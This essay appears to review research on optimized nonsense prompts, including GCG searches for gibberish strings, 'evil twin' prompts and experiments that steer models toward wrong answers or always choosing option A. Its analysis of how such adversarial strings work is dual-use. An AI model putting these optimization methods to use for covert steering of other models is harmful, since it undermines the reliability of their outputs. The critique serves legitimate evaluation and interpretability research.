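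"Irrelevant" describes the vocabulary of these prompts better than their structure. The prompt selected for Qwen3.5-27B on multiple-choice science questions describes four tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot. Its instructions are to place that tile, ignore the others, explain nothing and finish with a letter. A person who saw this above a question with four options would probably understand what to do. Batorski and colleagues describe the four catalogue cards in a similar prompt as a reframing of the four answer options. They also compared the model's internal vectors for the prompts with those for descriptions of the tasks, and found the irrelevant prompts about as dissimilar to the tasks as random text. This comparison probably depends more on the subject of a text than on the structure of the choice it describes.

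In a search for one prompt for all seven benchmarks, the best for Qwen3.5-27B was a plainer instruction to remove conversation, context and justification and give only the answer. It averaged 73.3, about the same as the separate prompts about scrolls and tiles, so the imagery seems unnecessary for the gain, at least on this model.

Such an instruction may help because responses were limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning can easily lead to a longer response, which the limit would cut off before the answer. The results support this explanation. When prompted to consider general principles first, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 54.1 percent of the school mathematics problems, fewer than the much smaller OLMo model (65.7 percent). Irrelevant prompts raised its score to 92.0 percent. On simple science questions, which need little reasoning, irrelevant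 prompts did no better than chain of thought (95.7 against 95.8 percent).

Shorter responses may not fully explain the higher scores. The prompt for competition mathematics contains instructions to describe the scratch of a quill and the smell of ink, but no request for brevity. Qwen3.5-27B scored 46 percent with it, compared with 33 percent with chain of thought. When the researchers rebuilt one murder mystery prompt piece by piece on the smallest model, the formatting instruction alone left accuracy near chance. Adding a duty, a tone and a role helped, and the prohibitions brought the largest final gain.

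Transfer between benchmarks also suggests that the form of the answer affects scores. With OLMo's prompts for medical questions, OLMo scored 14.2 percent on school mathematics and the smallest Qwen model scored 0.1 percent. The prompts may have called for an option letter where the question required a number, which would explain the near-zero score. Prompts transferred better between the two mathematics benchmarks.

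Batorski and colleagues conclude that their prompts also transfer poorly between models, but their evidence for this is less clear. They tested the two smallest models with prompts found on OLMo for the same benchmark. In five of six cases, the model scored within about five points of its score with its own prompts. In the sixth, on school mathematics, the score fell from 53.2 to 37.8 percent. Small losses are unsurprising where a model's own prompts had raised its score only a little.

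### Gibberish prompts for graduate-level questions

To find out whether the prompts had to be coherent, the researchers asked the generator for strings in which at least 65 percent of the tokens were invented. They tested these on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. This is part of one prompt that the search selected for accuracy:

> b9#yk-w3. n%r'1z. Halt. Pick the mark.

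| Model | Best standard prompt | Irrelevant prompt | Mostly gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

The first column shows the highest score from the main results. For the Llama and OLMo models, the paper's comparison uses lower figures, 28.9 and 25.6, which makes gibberish look better than it was. Only Qwen3.5-27B shows a large gain, and on that model gibberish did as well as readable irrelevant text.

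These strings also contain English. The rest of the prompt above includes "Stop now", "One char" and "Do not write more", and it ends by asking for only the option letter. Those phrases would be enough to make the responses short. Batorski and colleagues do not report testing the English words without the invented tokens, so the experiment shows that a model can follow a few plain words surrounded by invented tokens, but not that those tokens contribute anything.

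The researchers also looked for prompts that would make the models choose wrong answers, and report that gibberish worked at least as well as readable text. With gibberish prompts, the models chose wrong answers 63 to 83 percent of the time. Random guessing among four options is wrong 75 percent of the time, so most of these rates are little evidence that the prompts steered the models.

Gibberish prompts were much worse than readable ones at making Qwen3.5-27B always choose option A, scoring 56.7 percent against 99.7 percent. The readable prompts used images of being first, such as a cave where only the first breath is visible. Here the model's behaviour followed the meaning of the text, even though the cave prompt referred only to the first in a sequence of options and never named option A.

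### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A formatting effect is impossible in the sentiment and news experiments, because the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed label words instead of reading a written reply. A direct check for *Spurious Prompts* would raise the 256-token limit, give every prompt the same closing instruction, and count the responses with no usable answer. Its researchers gave their direct steering commands the same closing line, but they don't report a test with a higher limit or how many responses were cut off.

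Selection can inflate a comparison because a prompt may win by luck on a few questions. All three searches therefore used separate test questions, but some of these test sets were small. The steps between scores suggest that *Spurious Prompts* used 90 questions from GPQA and 50 murder mysteries. On GPQA, irrelevant prompts led PromptWizard by 54.4 to 49.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B, a difference of about four questions. Chance is unlikely to explain the leads of six to nine points on school mathematics, medicine and a broad set of 800 exam questions.

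The second problem is unequal effort. A search tries many prompts but is often compared with a single human-written one, and using separate test questions does not correct for this. The three human-written prompts for rewriting reviews scored between 47.4 and 62.3, so choosing the best of a few would have changed that comparison. A fair test would give readable, relevant prompts and random strings the same number of attempts. PromptWizard comes closest for readable prompts, but it uses a different search and its prompts are nearly three times as long. Deng and colleagues tested random tokens, but not the best of many random strings.

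Researchers could test whether a prompt specifies the task by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the label words. If the search used "great" and "terrible", a prompt that prepares the model to give a verdict should still work with "good" and "bad", but one that only balances the probabilities of the original two words might fail. Deng and colleagues got accuracies of 91 to 93 percent with three pairs of label words, but they apparently ran a new search for each pair. Their result shows that the search can adapt to different labels, but not whether any single prompt would work with more than one pair.

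## Tests of whether models can use information written in nonsense

A prompt can raise a task score just by changing the form of the answers, as the gibberish for graduate-level science questions probably did. A correct answer is stronger evidence that a model can use information in nonsense when the necessary fact appears only there. Duan and colleagues tested this with scrambled passages that they call unnatural language. They conclude that models can answer questions from such strings and even learn from them, because the strings contain "latent features" that models can use. The strength of their evidence depends largely on how much of the original wording survives the scrambling.

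### Scrambling a passage so that models can restore it

The search takes an ordinary passage S and looks for a string x from which models can reconstruct it. Each model receives x with an instruction t, such as a request to translate the string into natural language. The program then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the models give to the original passage:

score(x) = Σ log P_M(S | x, t), summed over all models M and instructions t

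Duan and colleagues used two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. Adding the logarithms of the passage's probability on each model favours strings that work on both. Suppose one string gives the passage a probability of 0.5 on Mistral but 0.001 on Vicuna, while another gives it 0.1 on both. Their scores are −7.6 and −4.6, so the search ranks the second string higher.

Each round works like a round of GCG, except that both models propose replacement tokens and the program scores every proposal on both.

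This search is easier than a cold-start search for an evil twin because it begins with every word of the passage, shuffled and with exclamation marks inserted at random. The search can overwrite words, but it favors only changes that make the passage easier to restore. When Duan and colleagues asked for translations of the finished strings, they recovered the exact original for 56 percent of the passages about invented facts and 66 percent of the arithmetic problems.

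One of the arithmetic problems contains the sentence "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." This is the unnatural version that Duan and colleagues print, divided into four parts and without the vertical bar at its start:

| Part of the string | Words and numbers from the original |
|---|---|
| `Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly .` | each, and, 7 |
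| `seastar collectedthe ‘’ kW)$, one !5 ! 14‘ starfish` | seastar, collected, one, 5, 14, starfish |
| `with sic}}_{\label Carly} arms.` | with, Carly, arms |
| `Onehorailey constructed WriteStatus($$\Toggle Zwezeichnung OK` | one (again) |

The string still contains all 12 different words and numbers. NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), a summary for the public from the National University of Singapore, uses it as an example of unnatural language, yet describes such language as having "no recognizable words".

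The scrambling removes the connection between the numbers and the animals. If the question asks for the total number of arms, the answer is 7 × 5 + 14 = 49. A reader could guess from "each", and from knowing that starfish usually have five arms, that the 5 belongs to the starfish. But there could still be either seven starfish and a seastar with 14 arms, or 14 starfish and a seastar with seven arms, which would give 14 × 5 + 7 = 77. The string has "14" directly before "starfish", so its word order favours the wrong answer.

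### Questions about invented facts and arithmetic

To prevent models from answering from memory, Duan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write short passages about fictional companies and people, and chose 100 that differed as much as possible. They scrambled the passages but asked the questions in plain English, and counted a reply as correct if it contained the expected keywords. For the arithmetic test, they chose 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems, and scrambled everything except the question.

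They also gave the models natural text and shuffled text, meaning the jumble of words and exclamation marks that the search starts from. The table shows the share of correct answers. The search used only the first two models.

| Model | Facts: shuffled | Facts: unnatural | Facts: natural | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: unnatural | Arithmetic: natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
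| Vicuna-7B | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Average of the last five | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

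The shuffled text shows how well a model can do with the words alone. On invented facts, shuffled text already gives a score of 0.54, so the search accounts for only part of the 0.80 reached with unnatural text. Unnatural text closes about 60 percent of the gap between shuffled and natural text on invented facts and about 45 percent on arithmetic. With only 100 arithmetic problems, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance cannot explain the average gain of 0.27 over shuffled text.

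The questions about invented facts often require little more than finding a keyword. For example, one passage says that EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative, and one of its questions is "Which company launched a new sustainable packing initiative?" The question repeats almost everything in the passage except the name, so a model only has to find something in the string that looks like a company name.

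Duan and colleagues added the arithmetic problems to rule out this shortcut. The answer to the starfish problem, 49, does not appear in the text, and a model that finds every number still has to work out what each one counts. Because the problems are public, models could have memorized them, but another comparison suggests that memorization contributes little. The researchers cut the natural text down to the 30 percent of tokens that most influenced the model, reducing the starfish problem to "Carly arms seastar." Four models each solved only 7 percent of the problems in this form.

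Less severe cuts, which left 70 percent of the tokens, gave scores between 0.12 and 0.25. The researchers present this as evidence that unnatural text preserves more of what models need, but the shortened starfish problem had lost the number 14, which made it unsolvable. The comparison shows that deleting numbers ruins an arithmetic problem, and it is weak evidence about how models read nonsense.

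### Which models do best

Mistral and Vicuna, the two models used in the search, averaged 0.31 on unnatural arithmetic, compared with 0.54 for the models not used in it. They are weaker at arithmetic in general, but they also kept a smaller share of their natural score (42 percent against 62). If the strings were a code fitted to Mistral and Vicuna, those two should have had an advantage. The results make more sense if the strings contain ordinary clues that more capable models are better at combining.

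The models' accuracy on unnatural arithmetic was 54 percent. NUS Computing gives it as about 61.6 percent, but that figure is the share of their natural-text accuracy that they kept. This share can also be misleading for single models. Llama 3 8B appears to have kept 86 percent of its arithmetic score, but only because it did poorly on natural text (0.58). When the researchers gave the text in one message and the question in the next, the same model scored 0.77 on natural text and 0.40 on unnatural text, so it kept 52 percent. In this format, the five models averaged 0.86 on unnatural facts and 0.51 on unnatural arithmetic, similar to the main results.

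Base models, which have learned only to continue text and have not been trained as chatbots, also show the effect. When Duan and colleagues put eight solved problems in ordinary English before each unnatural one, Mistral-7B solved 38 percent of the unnatural problems and Llama 3 8B solved 42 percent, about half as many as they solved in natural text.

Restoring a passage and using it seem to be partly separate abilities. Two thirds of the arithmetic strings led to a perfect translation, but Mistral and Vicuna together solved less than a third of the problems. If those two models also made the translations, asking them to restore the text before answering might raise their average to about one half (0.66 × 0.74 = 0.49). The search rewarded strings that produce the original passage on request, and a question about the passage's content, such as one about starfish, doesn't include that request.

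### What the search adds to the shuffled words

Because shuffled text already contains all the words, its lower scores need an explanation. The strings that Duan and colleagues print suggest that the search puts some of the words back in order. The sentence "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative" became a string that begins as follows:

> EcoGardenslaz proceeded thus,- sust "able deix um nouvelles packstoff launchedierteutabetLng initiative

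Only "launched" is far from its original place. The string also replaces English words with foreign ones, as some evil twins do. "Nouvelles" is French for "new", and "Packstoff" is German for packaging material. The exclamation marks in the starting string may make the reordering possible, because they give the search spare positions, so it can put a word where it helps.

Another example, about the stock price of a company called GoldMine, keeps "The", "stock", "price", "Inc." and "20%" in their original order but omits "increased". An English reader could not tell whether the price rose or fell. The only trace of the increase may be the fragment "weekestig", which contains "stig", the stem of the Swedish and Danish verbs for "rise".

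Some of the added tokens may work as instructions. The EcoGardens string ends with a jumble that includes "sentence", "grammar" and "Parse", which could lead a model to restore the sentence. Such tokens would raise the search's score without carrying information about EcoGardens.

Three examples cannot show that word order accounts for the gain, and the starfish string is still badly out of order. As further baselines, researchers could keep all the original words in order and surround them with junk, or generate many random shuffles and pick the one from which the models can best restore the passage. If either did as well as the optimized strings, the optimized gibberish would have no special role.

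Larger models may also depend less on word order. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trains models on "impossible languages", which are natural languages with the words systematically shuffled, reversed or otherwise rearranged. It reports that models can learn such languages if the meaning survives, and that larger models are less sensitive to structure. It measures learning by perplexity, which does not show whether a model can answer questions about the altered text. Still, the Llama 3 results fit this pattern, with the 8-billion-parameter version scoring 0.29 on shuffled facts and the 70-billion-parameter version scoring 0.73. Newer and more capable models would probably do better on unnatural text than those in the table, but they might also do better on plain shuffled text.

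### Training on unnatural instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from unnatural language. They used LIMA, a collection of about 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, used to train base models to follow instructions. Most of the instructions were too long for the search, so GPT-4 shortened them. The researchers replaced each shortened instruction with an unnatural version, left the answers in ordinary English, and trained three base models on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on the shortened natural instructions, on random tokens, and on answers with no instructions.

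GPT-4o then compared answers from the models trained on unnatural and natural instructions, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50 percent means both groups of models did equally well. The models trained on unnatural instructions won 49.78 percent of comparisons for Llama 3 8B, 47.13 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 52.22 percent for Llama 3 70B, an average of 49.71 percent.

A model can learn much of the skill of following instructions from answers alone, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that the models learned the skill from nonsense. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the LIMA answers with every instruction left blank. It won 43.3 percent of comparisons with a version trained on the full instructions, while the base model without this training won 2.4 percent. A win rate near 50 percent should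 therefore be compared with about 43 percent rather than zero.

Hewitt and colleagues attribute this to what the base model has already learned. Before the extra training, Llama 2 gave the correct answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to some other instruction 80.4 percent of the time. After training on instructions, the figure was 77.4 percent. The base model could already match answers to instructions, but it gave some other continuation, such as a further instruction, a higher probability than any answer. Training on answers makes answer-like text more likely. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also finds that models trained on responses alone can process instructions. Even narrow training helps. A Llama 2 model that Hewitt and colleagues trained only to write poems from titles won 22.9 percent of comparisons on general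 requests.

Duan and colleagues report that unnatural instructions led to much higher win rates than random or blank ones. Their blank baseline may have been weaker than necessary, because they trained every model for ten passes through the data. Hewitt and colleagues instead chose the number of passes separately for each method. The size of the advantage is clearer on MixEval, which combines questions with known answers from many other tests.

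| Instructions used in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unnatural | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Blank | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

Training Gemma with blank instructions lowered its score by only 2.3 points, so the tie between natural and unnatural instructions is weak evidence that it can use the unnatural ones. On the multiple-choice half of the test, Llama 3 8B did better after training with blank instructions (57.9 percent) than with natural ones (54.5 percent). The evidence is much stronger for Llama 3 70B, which scored 11.7 points higher with unnatural instructions than with blank ones and so must have learned something from the content of the strings. All three models did worse with random instructions than with blank ones, perhaps because the random ones taught them that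 an instruction has nothing to do with its answer.

Duan and colleagues did not train any model on shuffled instructions, so the training experiments lack the baseline that was informative in the question-answering tests. If an unnatural instruction keeps words such as "recipe" and "tiramisu", a model can connect them with the answer regardless of the surrounding text, so shuffled instructions might have worked just as well.

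A further experiment with GSM8K has the same gap. The researchers made unnatural versions of 1,333 training problems and 654 test problems, then trained four models on natural, unnatural, random or blank problems. On the unnatural test problems, the models averaged 31.8 percent after training on unnatural problems, 20.6 percent after natural ones, 14.5 percent after blank ones and 11.9 percent after random ones. The researchers conclude that unnatural language contains patterns of its own that a model can learn. The improvement may instead come from practice in ignoring junk and rearranging words, which training on shuffled problems would also have provided.

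### The argument about features in images

The phrase "not bugs but features" alludes to research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied images with small changes that people barely notice but that make a classifier give the wrong label. They argued that the changes exploit real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had treated such errors as accidents of the model or its training data.

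They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they measure a feature in two ways:

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all permitted small changes δ

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the class in ordinary images but stops predicting it after the worst permitted change. Suppose a faint texture has a usefulness of 0.5, and a permitted change can always shift it by 0.8 in the wrong direction. Its robust usefulness is then −0.3, so the altered texture indicates the wrong class.

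The argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary images contain features that are useful but non-robust, and people cannot make sense of them.
2. Training for accuracy makes a classifier use any feature that helps, whether or not people can recognize it.
3. Adversarial changes can work by altering these features.
4. Different classifiers learn similar non-robust features from similar data, which is why an altered image often fools several of them.

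To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images so that a classifier mistook each one for a randomly chosen class, then relabelled each image with that class. A picture that people would still recognize as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it reached 63.3 percent accuracy, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent by chance.

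In a stricter version, all pictures with the same original label got the same new label, so every dog might be labeled a cat. Relying on anything recognizable in the pictures would now lead the new classifier to wrong answers, yet it still reached 43.7 percent accuracy. It could do so only if the tiny changes contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

The explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that use no such features. A new classifier could not learn from them, and they did not transfer to other models. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of model weights, and distinguishes them from examples that exploit features of the data.

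### Whether the argument works for text

Duan and colleagues showed that strings found with Mistral and Vicuna also helped Llama, Gemma and GPT models answer questions. This is good evidence that unnatural language isn't a "bug", if that means an accident of a single model. But the strings also contain English words that all these models know, so they would transfer even without any hidden features.

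Those words also weaken the first premise. In the stricter image experiment, the recognizable content pointed to the wrong label, so the new classifier could succeed only by using patterns that people overlook. In the starfish problem, a model needs the recognizable content to get the right answer. The experiments with unnatural language do not separate the effect of the familiar words from that of the gibberish around them.

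Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably contain words from the original. When they started the search without those words and barred it from adding them, they found performance "significantly sub-optimal", though they give no figures. This seriously weakens the claim that the strings carry their meaning in a form people cannot read. Such strings may still exist, and the search may have missed them, because GCG often fails when it starts from arbitrary tokens. Some evil twins share hardly any words with the sentence whose effect they match, but this doesn't show that they carry facts a model can use to answer questions.

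The researchers' own account of how models process the strings also suggests that the gibberish matters little. Based on measurements of token importance and internal vectors, they propose that models filter out the noise, pick out the keywords and use the question to infer how these fit together. If so, the useful parts of the strings are mostly ordinary words. The strings work better than shuffled text, so the search adds something, but that could be a better word order or a few foreign synonyms.

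Whether people can read the strings needs a separate test. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed what labels a computer would give to adversarial images. Their guesses matched the computer's labels well above chance, even though the images had seemed meaningless to people. Duan and colleagues call their strings incomprehensible to humans but report no comparable test.

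A closer equivalent of the relabelling experiment would use prompts whose visible words suggest the wrong meaning. Researchers could take an instruction about aerating soil and add optimized gibberish until a model responds as if asked about tax returns. They could then train a new model on many such strings, each paired with the answer to the concealed request, and test it on ordinary instructions. For comparison, they could train a second model with blank instructions, to measure how much it learns from the answers alone, and a third with the same visible instructions plus random gibberish, to measure how much it learns from the visible words. If the model trained on optimized gibberish did better than both, it would have learned something about ordinary language from it.

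## Deleting, replacing and reordering the tokens

Duan and colleagues' experiments left open whether the gibberish around the familiar words affects the model's response. Researchers can test this directly by deleting, replacing or moving a string's tokens and checking whether the model still responds as before. Studies that did this seem to disagree, since some found tokens that the prompt works without and others found that losing almost any token ruins it. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study chose which tokens to change and how it decided that a prompt had failed.

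### One string taken apart

The most detailed study of this kind is *Evil twins are not that evil*. Rakotonirina and colleagues had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia by always choosing the most probable token. They then used GCG to search for a ten-token prompt that leads to exactly the same continuation. They excluded continuations that resembled the real article, because the model might have memorized those. This left 208 nonsense prompts, whose continuations averaged about eight tokens. Despite the paper's title, these prompts are more like LM Babel prompts than Melamed and colleagues' evil twins, because each has to produce only one text.

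One of the strings is the following, which also has an unprintable character after "Mat":

> pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat embry "

Pythia continues the prompt with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The original passage ended with a magazine critic's name, "wrote" and an opening quotation mark.

To find out which tokens were necessary, the researchers deleted each one in turn and kept the shortened string if it still produced the exact continuation. They repeated this until any further deletion changed the output. This removed half of the film string's tokens ("proper", "SP", "184", "Mat" and the unprintable character), leaving "pulls Ryan critics embry" and the quotation mark.

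The last token is a quotation mark, which makes a quoted opinion a natural continuation. Judging by meaning alone, "critics" is probably a key token, which only a few related tokens could replace. "Pulls", "Ryan" and "embry" look more like filler tokens, which have to be present but could be almost anything. "Ryan" may still help by naming the person quoted.

Overall, 73 percent of the prompts could lose at least one token, and those lost 2.6 on average. The average across all prompts was about 1.9 of the ten tokens. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and similar tokens made up 47 percent of the deleted tokens but 24 percent of those that remained. These figures imply that about 31 percent of such tokens were unnecessary, compared with 14 percent of the tokens that look like language. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that prompts contain unnecessary tokens because the search has to fill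 ten positions even when fewer would be enough.

The last token was almost always necessary. The researchers also looked up how often neighbouring tokens occur together in the Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia was trained. Most pairs inside the nonsense prompts never occur there. But the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as pairs in ordinary text, so the end of the prompt usually leads naturally into the continuation.

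### Key tokens and fillers

The researchers next tried replacing each token in the shortened prompts with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. About 76 percent of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of substitutes was 303, but half the tokens had 15 or fewer. The last token had almost none, and tokens near the end generally had fewer than tokens near the start.

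When a token had few substitutes, they tended to be related to it and to one another. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Some were more loosely related, such as "then" for "before". Large sets of substitutes were mostly a jumble of word fragments, numbers and surnames such as "Moore", "Brown" and "Smith".

A filler can still carry information. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that numbers may be interchangeable where the continuation depends on the presence of a quantity or date but not on its value. Common surnames could work the same way by indicating that the text is about a person. The difference between key tokens and fillers is a matter of degree. The researchers' colour-coded examples divide tokens at 50 substitutes, but nothing in the results suggests a sharp change at that number.

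Some of the strings nearly make sense in English. One reads "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", and Pythia continues it with "to sell it to pay off her debts." When a pair of brackets replaces "creditors", Anne instead decides to take a break from her work and go for a walk. When "Im" replaces "Anne", the continuation becomes "to sell it to a wealthy collector". An English reader could have predicted that the first replacement would remove the debts and the second would remove "her".

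### Whether the parts combine

These examples suggest that tokens in a nonsense prompt contribute some of their own meaning. In another string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the reference from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Replacing "feather" with "bands" changed a comparison with a single bird to a comparison with a single band.

To test whether this happens generally, Rakotonirina and colleagues collected the replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3 percent of the total. They used word vectors to measure whether the original and replacement tokens were each closer in meaning to the old word or the new one. The replacement token was closer to the new word in 59 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for the original token.

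If the parts combined reliably, the first figure would be near 100 percent and the second near zero, because the original token would be related to the word that disappeared. Instead, the original token was about as likely to be closer to one word as to the other. The replacements show only a weak tendency in the expected direction, and it comes from a small group of cases in which the rest of the continuation did not change. Word vectors are also a crude measure of meaning and may have missed some connections.

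### The same damage to ordinary text

To check whether unnecessary tokens are specific to nonsense prompts, the researchers deleted tokens from the original Wikipedia passages in the same way. More than 99.5 percent of the passages could be shortened without changing the continuation, and on average they lost 23.8 of their 39 tokens, or 61 percent. Some of the deleted tokens were close to the continuation, since 95 percent of the passages lost at least one of their last ten.

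Some deletions removed only a modifier and left a grammatical phrase. Many others turned a good sentence into something like a telegram or an unstructured list of tokens. As in the nonsense prompts, the last token mattered most, and the remaining tokens included both key tokens and fillers.

The researchers repeated the experiment on five other models. The averages below include prompts that could not be shortened.

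| Model | Nonsense prompts tested | Tokens removed from nonsense prompts (of 10) | Tokens removed from natural prompts (of about 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 1.2 | 21.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 1.9 | 23.8 |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 2.9 | 23.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 1.2 | 23.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 1.2 | 24.0 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 0.4 | 21.4 |

This comparison is the best evidence that nonsense prompts work through ordinary features of how models process text. But it does not show that models ignore 61 percent of what they read, because the program searches for tokens it can delete. A 39-token passage offers 39 possible first deletions, and only one has to work. After 24 rounds, the program has selected one short string from a huge number of possibilities, much as GCG does. A few random deletions might make the same passage stop working.

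The percentages also depend on the starting length. The Wikipedia passages contain many details irrelevant to the next eight tokens, whereas the search had only ten positions to fill, so the nonsense prompts had fewer tokens that could be deleted. After the deletions, a natural prompt for Pythia-6.9B still had about 15 tokens and a nonsense prompt about eight. The nonsense prompt therefore produces the same continuation with roughly half as many tokens.

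OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only model trained to follow instructions, is an exception. Only 27 percent of its nonsense prompts could lose any token, although its natural prompts could lose about as many as those of the other models. With 104 prompts and only one such model, it is hard to say whether instruction training caused the difference. If it did, that would matter because most people use models trained this way.

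Which words are unnecessary in ordinary text may depend on the purpose. The tokens that Rakotonirina and colleagues list as most typical of the deleted material are all common function words and punctuation marks. *DiffuMask* (2026), which uses a diffusion language model to shorten prompts, found that in ten samples from each of three datasets, the deleted tokens had roughly the same mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech as the full prompts. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a ranking of individual tokens favours common ones, and function words are the most common.

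### Why LM Babel prompts seem more fragile

The 20-token prompts in Cherepanova and Zou's *Talking Nonsense* appear much easier to break. According to the introduction, the success rate is below 20 percent after one token is removed. The results section gives a weaker figure. Removing or replacing one token broke over 70 percent of the prompts that had worked, and changing two or more broke over 90 percent.

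These results agree with the Pythia experiments better than they seem to. Cherepanova and Zou damaged tokens at random, while Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for tokens that the prompt could spare. Suppose 4 of the 20 tokens in a prompt are unnecessary, close to the 19 percent found on Pythia-6.9B. The prompt can be shortened, yet deleting one token at random would break it 80 percent of the time. Deleting two at random would break it about 97 percent of the time:

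chance of surviving two deletions = 4/20 × 3/19 ≈ 0.03

Removing all the punctuation broke 97 percent of the LM Babel prompts, although punctuation and similar tokens were the most dispensable in the Pythia prompts. The difference may arise because the LM Babel test usually removed several tokens at once. If each punctuation token had a 31 percent chance of being unnecessary, as on Pythia, and these chances were independent, a prompt with three of them would survive only 3 percent of the time (0.31³). This rough calculation applies a figure from one model to others, but it shows that punctuation need not have a special role.

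Rakotonirina and colleagues also ran a shorter search, with at most 50 rounds of GCG compared with 1,000 for LM Babel, so more of their tokens may have been left over from early in the search. Their targets were easier too, because the model had already written them after an ordinary passage. Cherepanova and Zou's targets were sentences written by people, so their prompts probably contained fewer unneeded tokens.

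### Replacing tokens with a placeholder

Melamed and colleagues tested the guess that a few recognizable tokens produce an evil twin's effect and the rest can be ignored. They replaced each of the first six tokens of the prompt, one at a time, with the placeholder that a tokenizer uses for unknown text. They then measured the KL divergence between the answers to the intact and altered prompts, and did the same for the natural prompts.

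Contrary to the guess, replacing a token generally changed the answers more for a twin than for a natural prompt. On Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, replacing almost any token in a twin had some effect.

KL divergence detects damage that a comparison of the written text would miss. Suppose that after a replacement, the model's preferred token at each of eight positions falls in probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and a single alternative takes the remainder. The model still writes the same eight tokens when it always picks the most probable one, so Rakotonirina and colleagues would count the replacement as harmless. The divergence, however, is well above zero:

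KL = 8 × [0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.4)] ≈ 1.8

Using only one replacement also makes fillers hard to find. On Pythia-6.9B, about 300 of 10,000 substitutes worked in place of an average token. Many numbers or surnames might work in place of a filler even if a placeholder doesn't. A large effect from the placeholder therefore shows that something has to occupy the position, but not that the particular token matters.

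The comparison with natural prompts is harder to dismiss, because both kinds of prompt were tested with the same placeholder and the same measure. A request such as "Name two ways to aerate soil." is redundant enough that it usually keeps its meaning when it loses a word. A twin seems to be less redundant, which fits the finding that ten-token nonsense prompts have fewer dispensable tokens than Wikipedia passages. However, the test covered only the first six positions, so it left out the end of longer prompts, where damage to both kinds of text was greatest in the Pythia experiments.

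### Changing the order

Rakotonirina and colleagues expected the last token's position to matter and the other tokens to work as an unordered collection of keywords. They shuffled each nonsense prompt ten times and compared the new continuations with the original using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling all the tokens gave an average score of 0.03. Keeping the last token in place raised this only to 0.06, so the order of the other tokens mattered too.

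This may be partly because shuffling separates the fragments of a word or breaks up short phrases. The researchers looked at pairs of neighbouring tokens that also occur together in the Pile, in either order. In 60.5 percent of these cases, the prompt used the order that is more common in the Pile. Neighbouring tokens in the nonsense prompts therefore tend slightly towards their normal order, but the prompts have nothing like the grammar of a sentence.

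Natural prompts did no better after shuffling, averaging 0.02 when all the tokens moved and 0.03 when the last token stayed in place. Because all these scores are close to the minimum, they cannot show which kind of prompt depends more on order. Melamed and colleagues repeatedly shuffled natural prompts and their twins, and used KL divergence, which does not have this limit, to check which prompt's answers changed more.

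| Model | How the search for the twin began | Pairs in which the natural prompt was more sensitive to order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all seven sizes | Arbitrary tokens | 100% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-4's guess | 97% |
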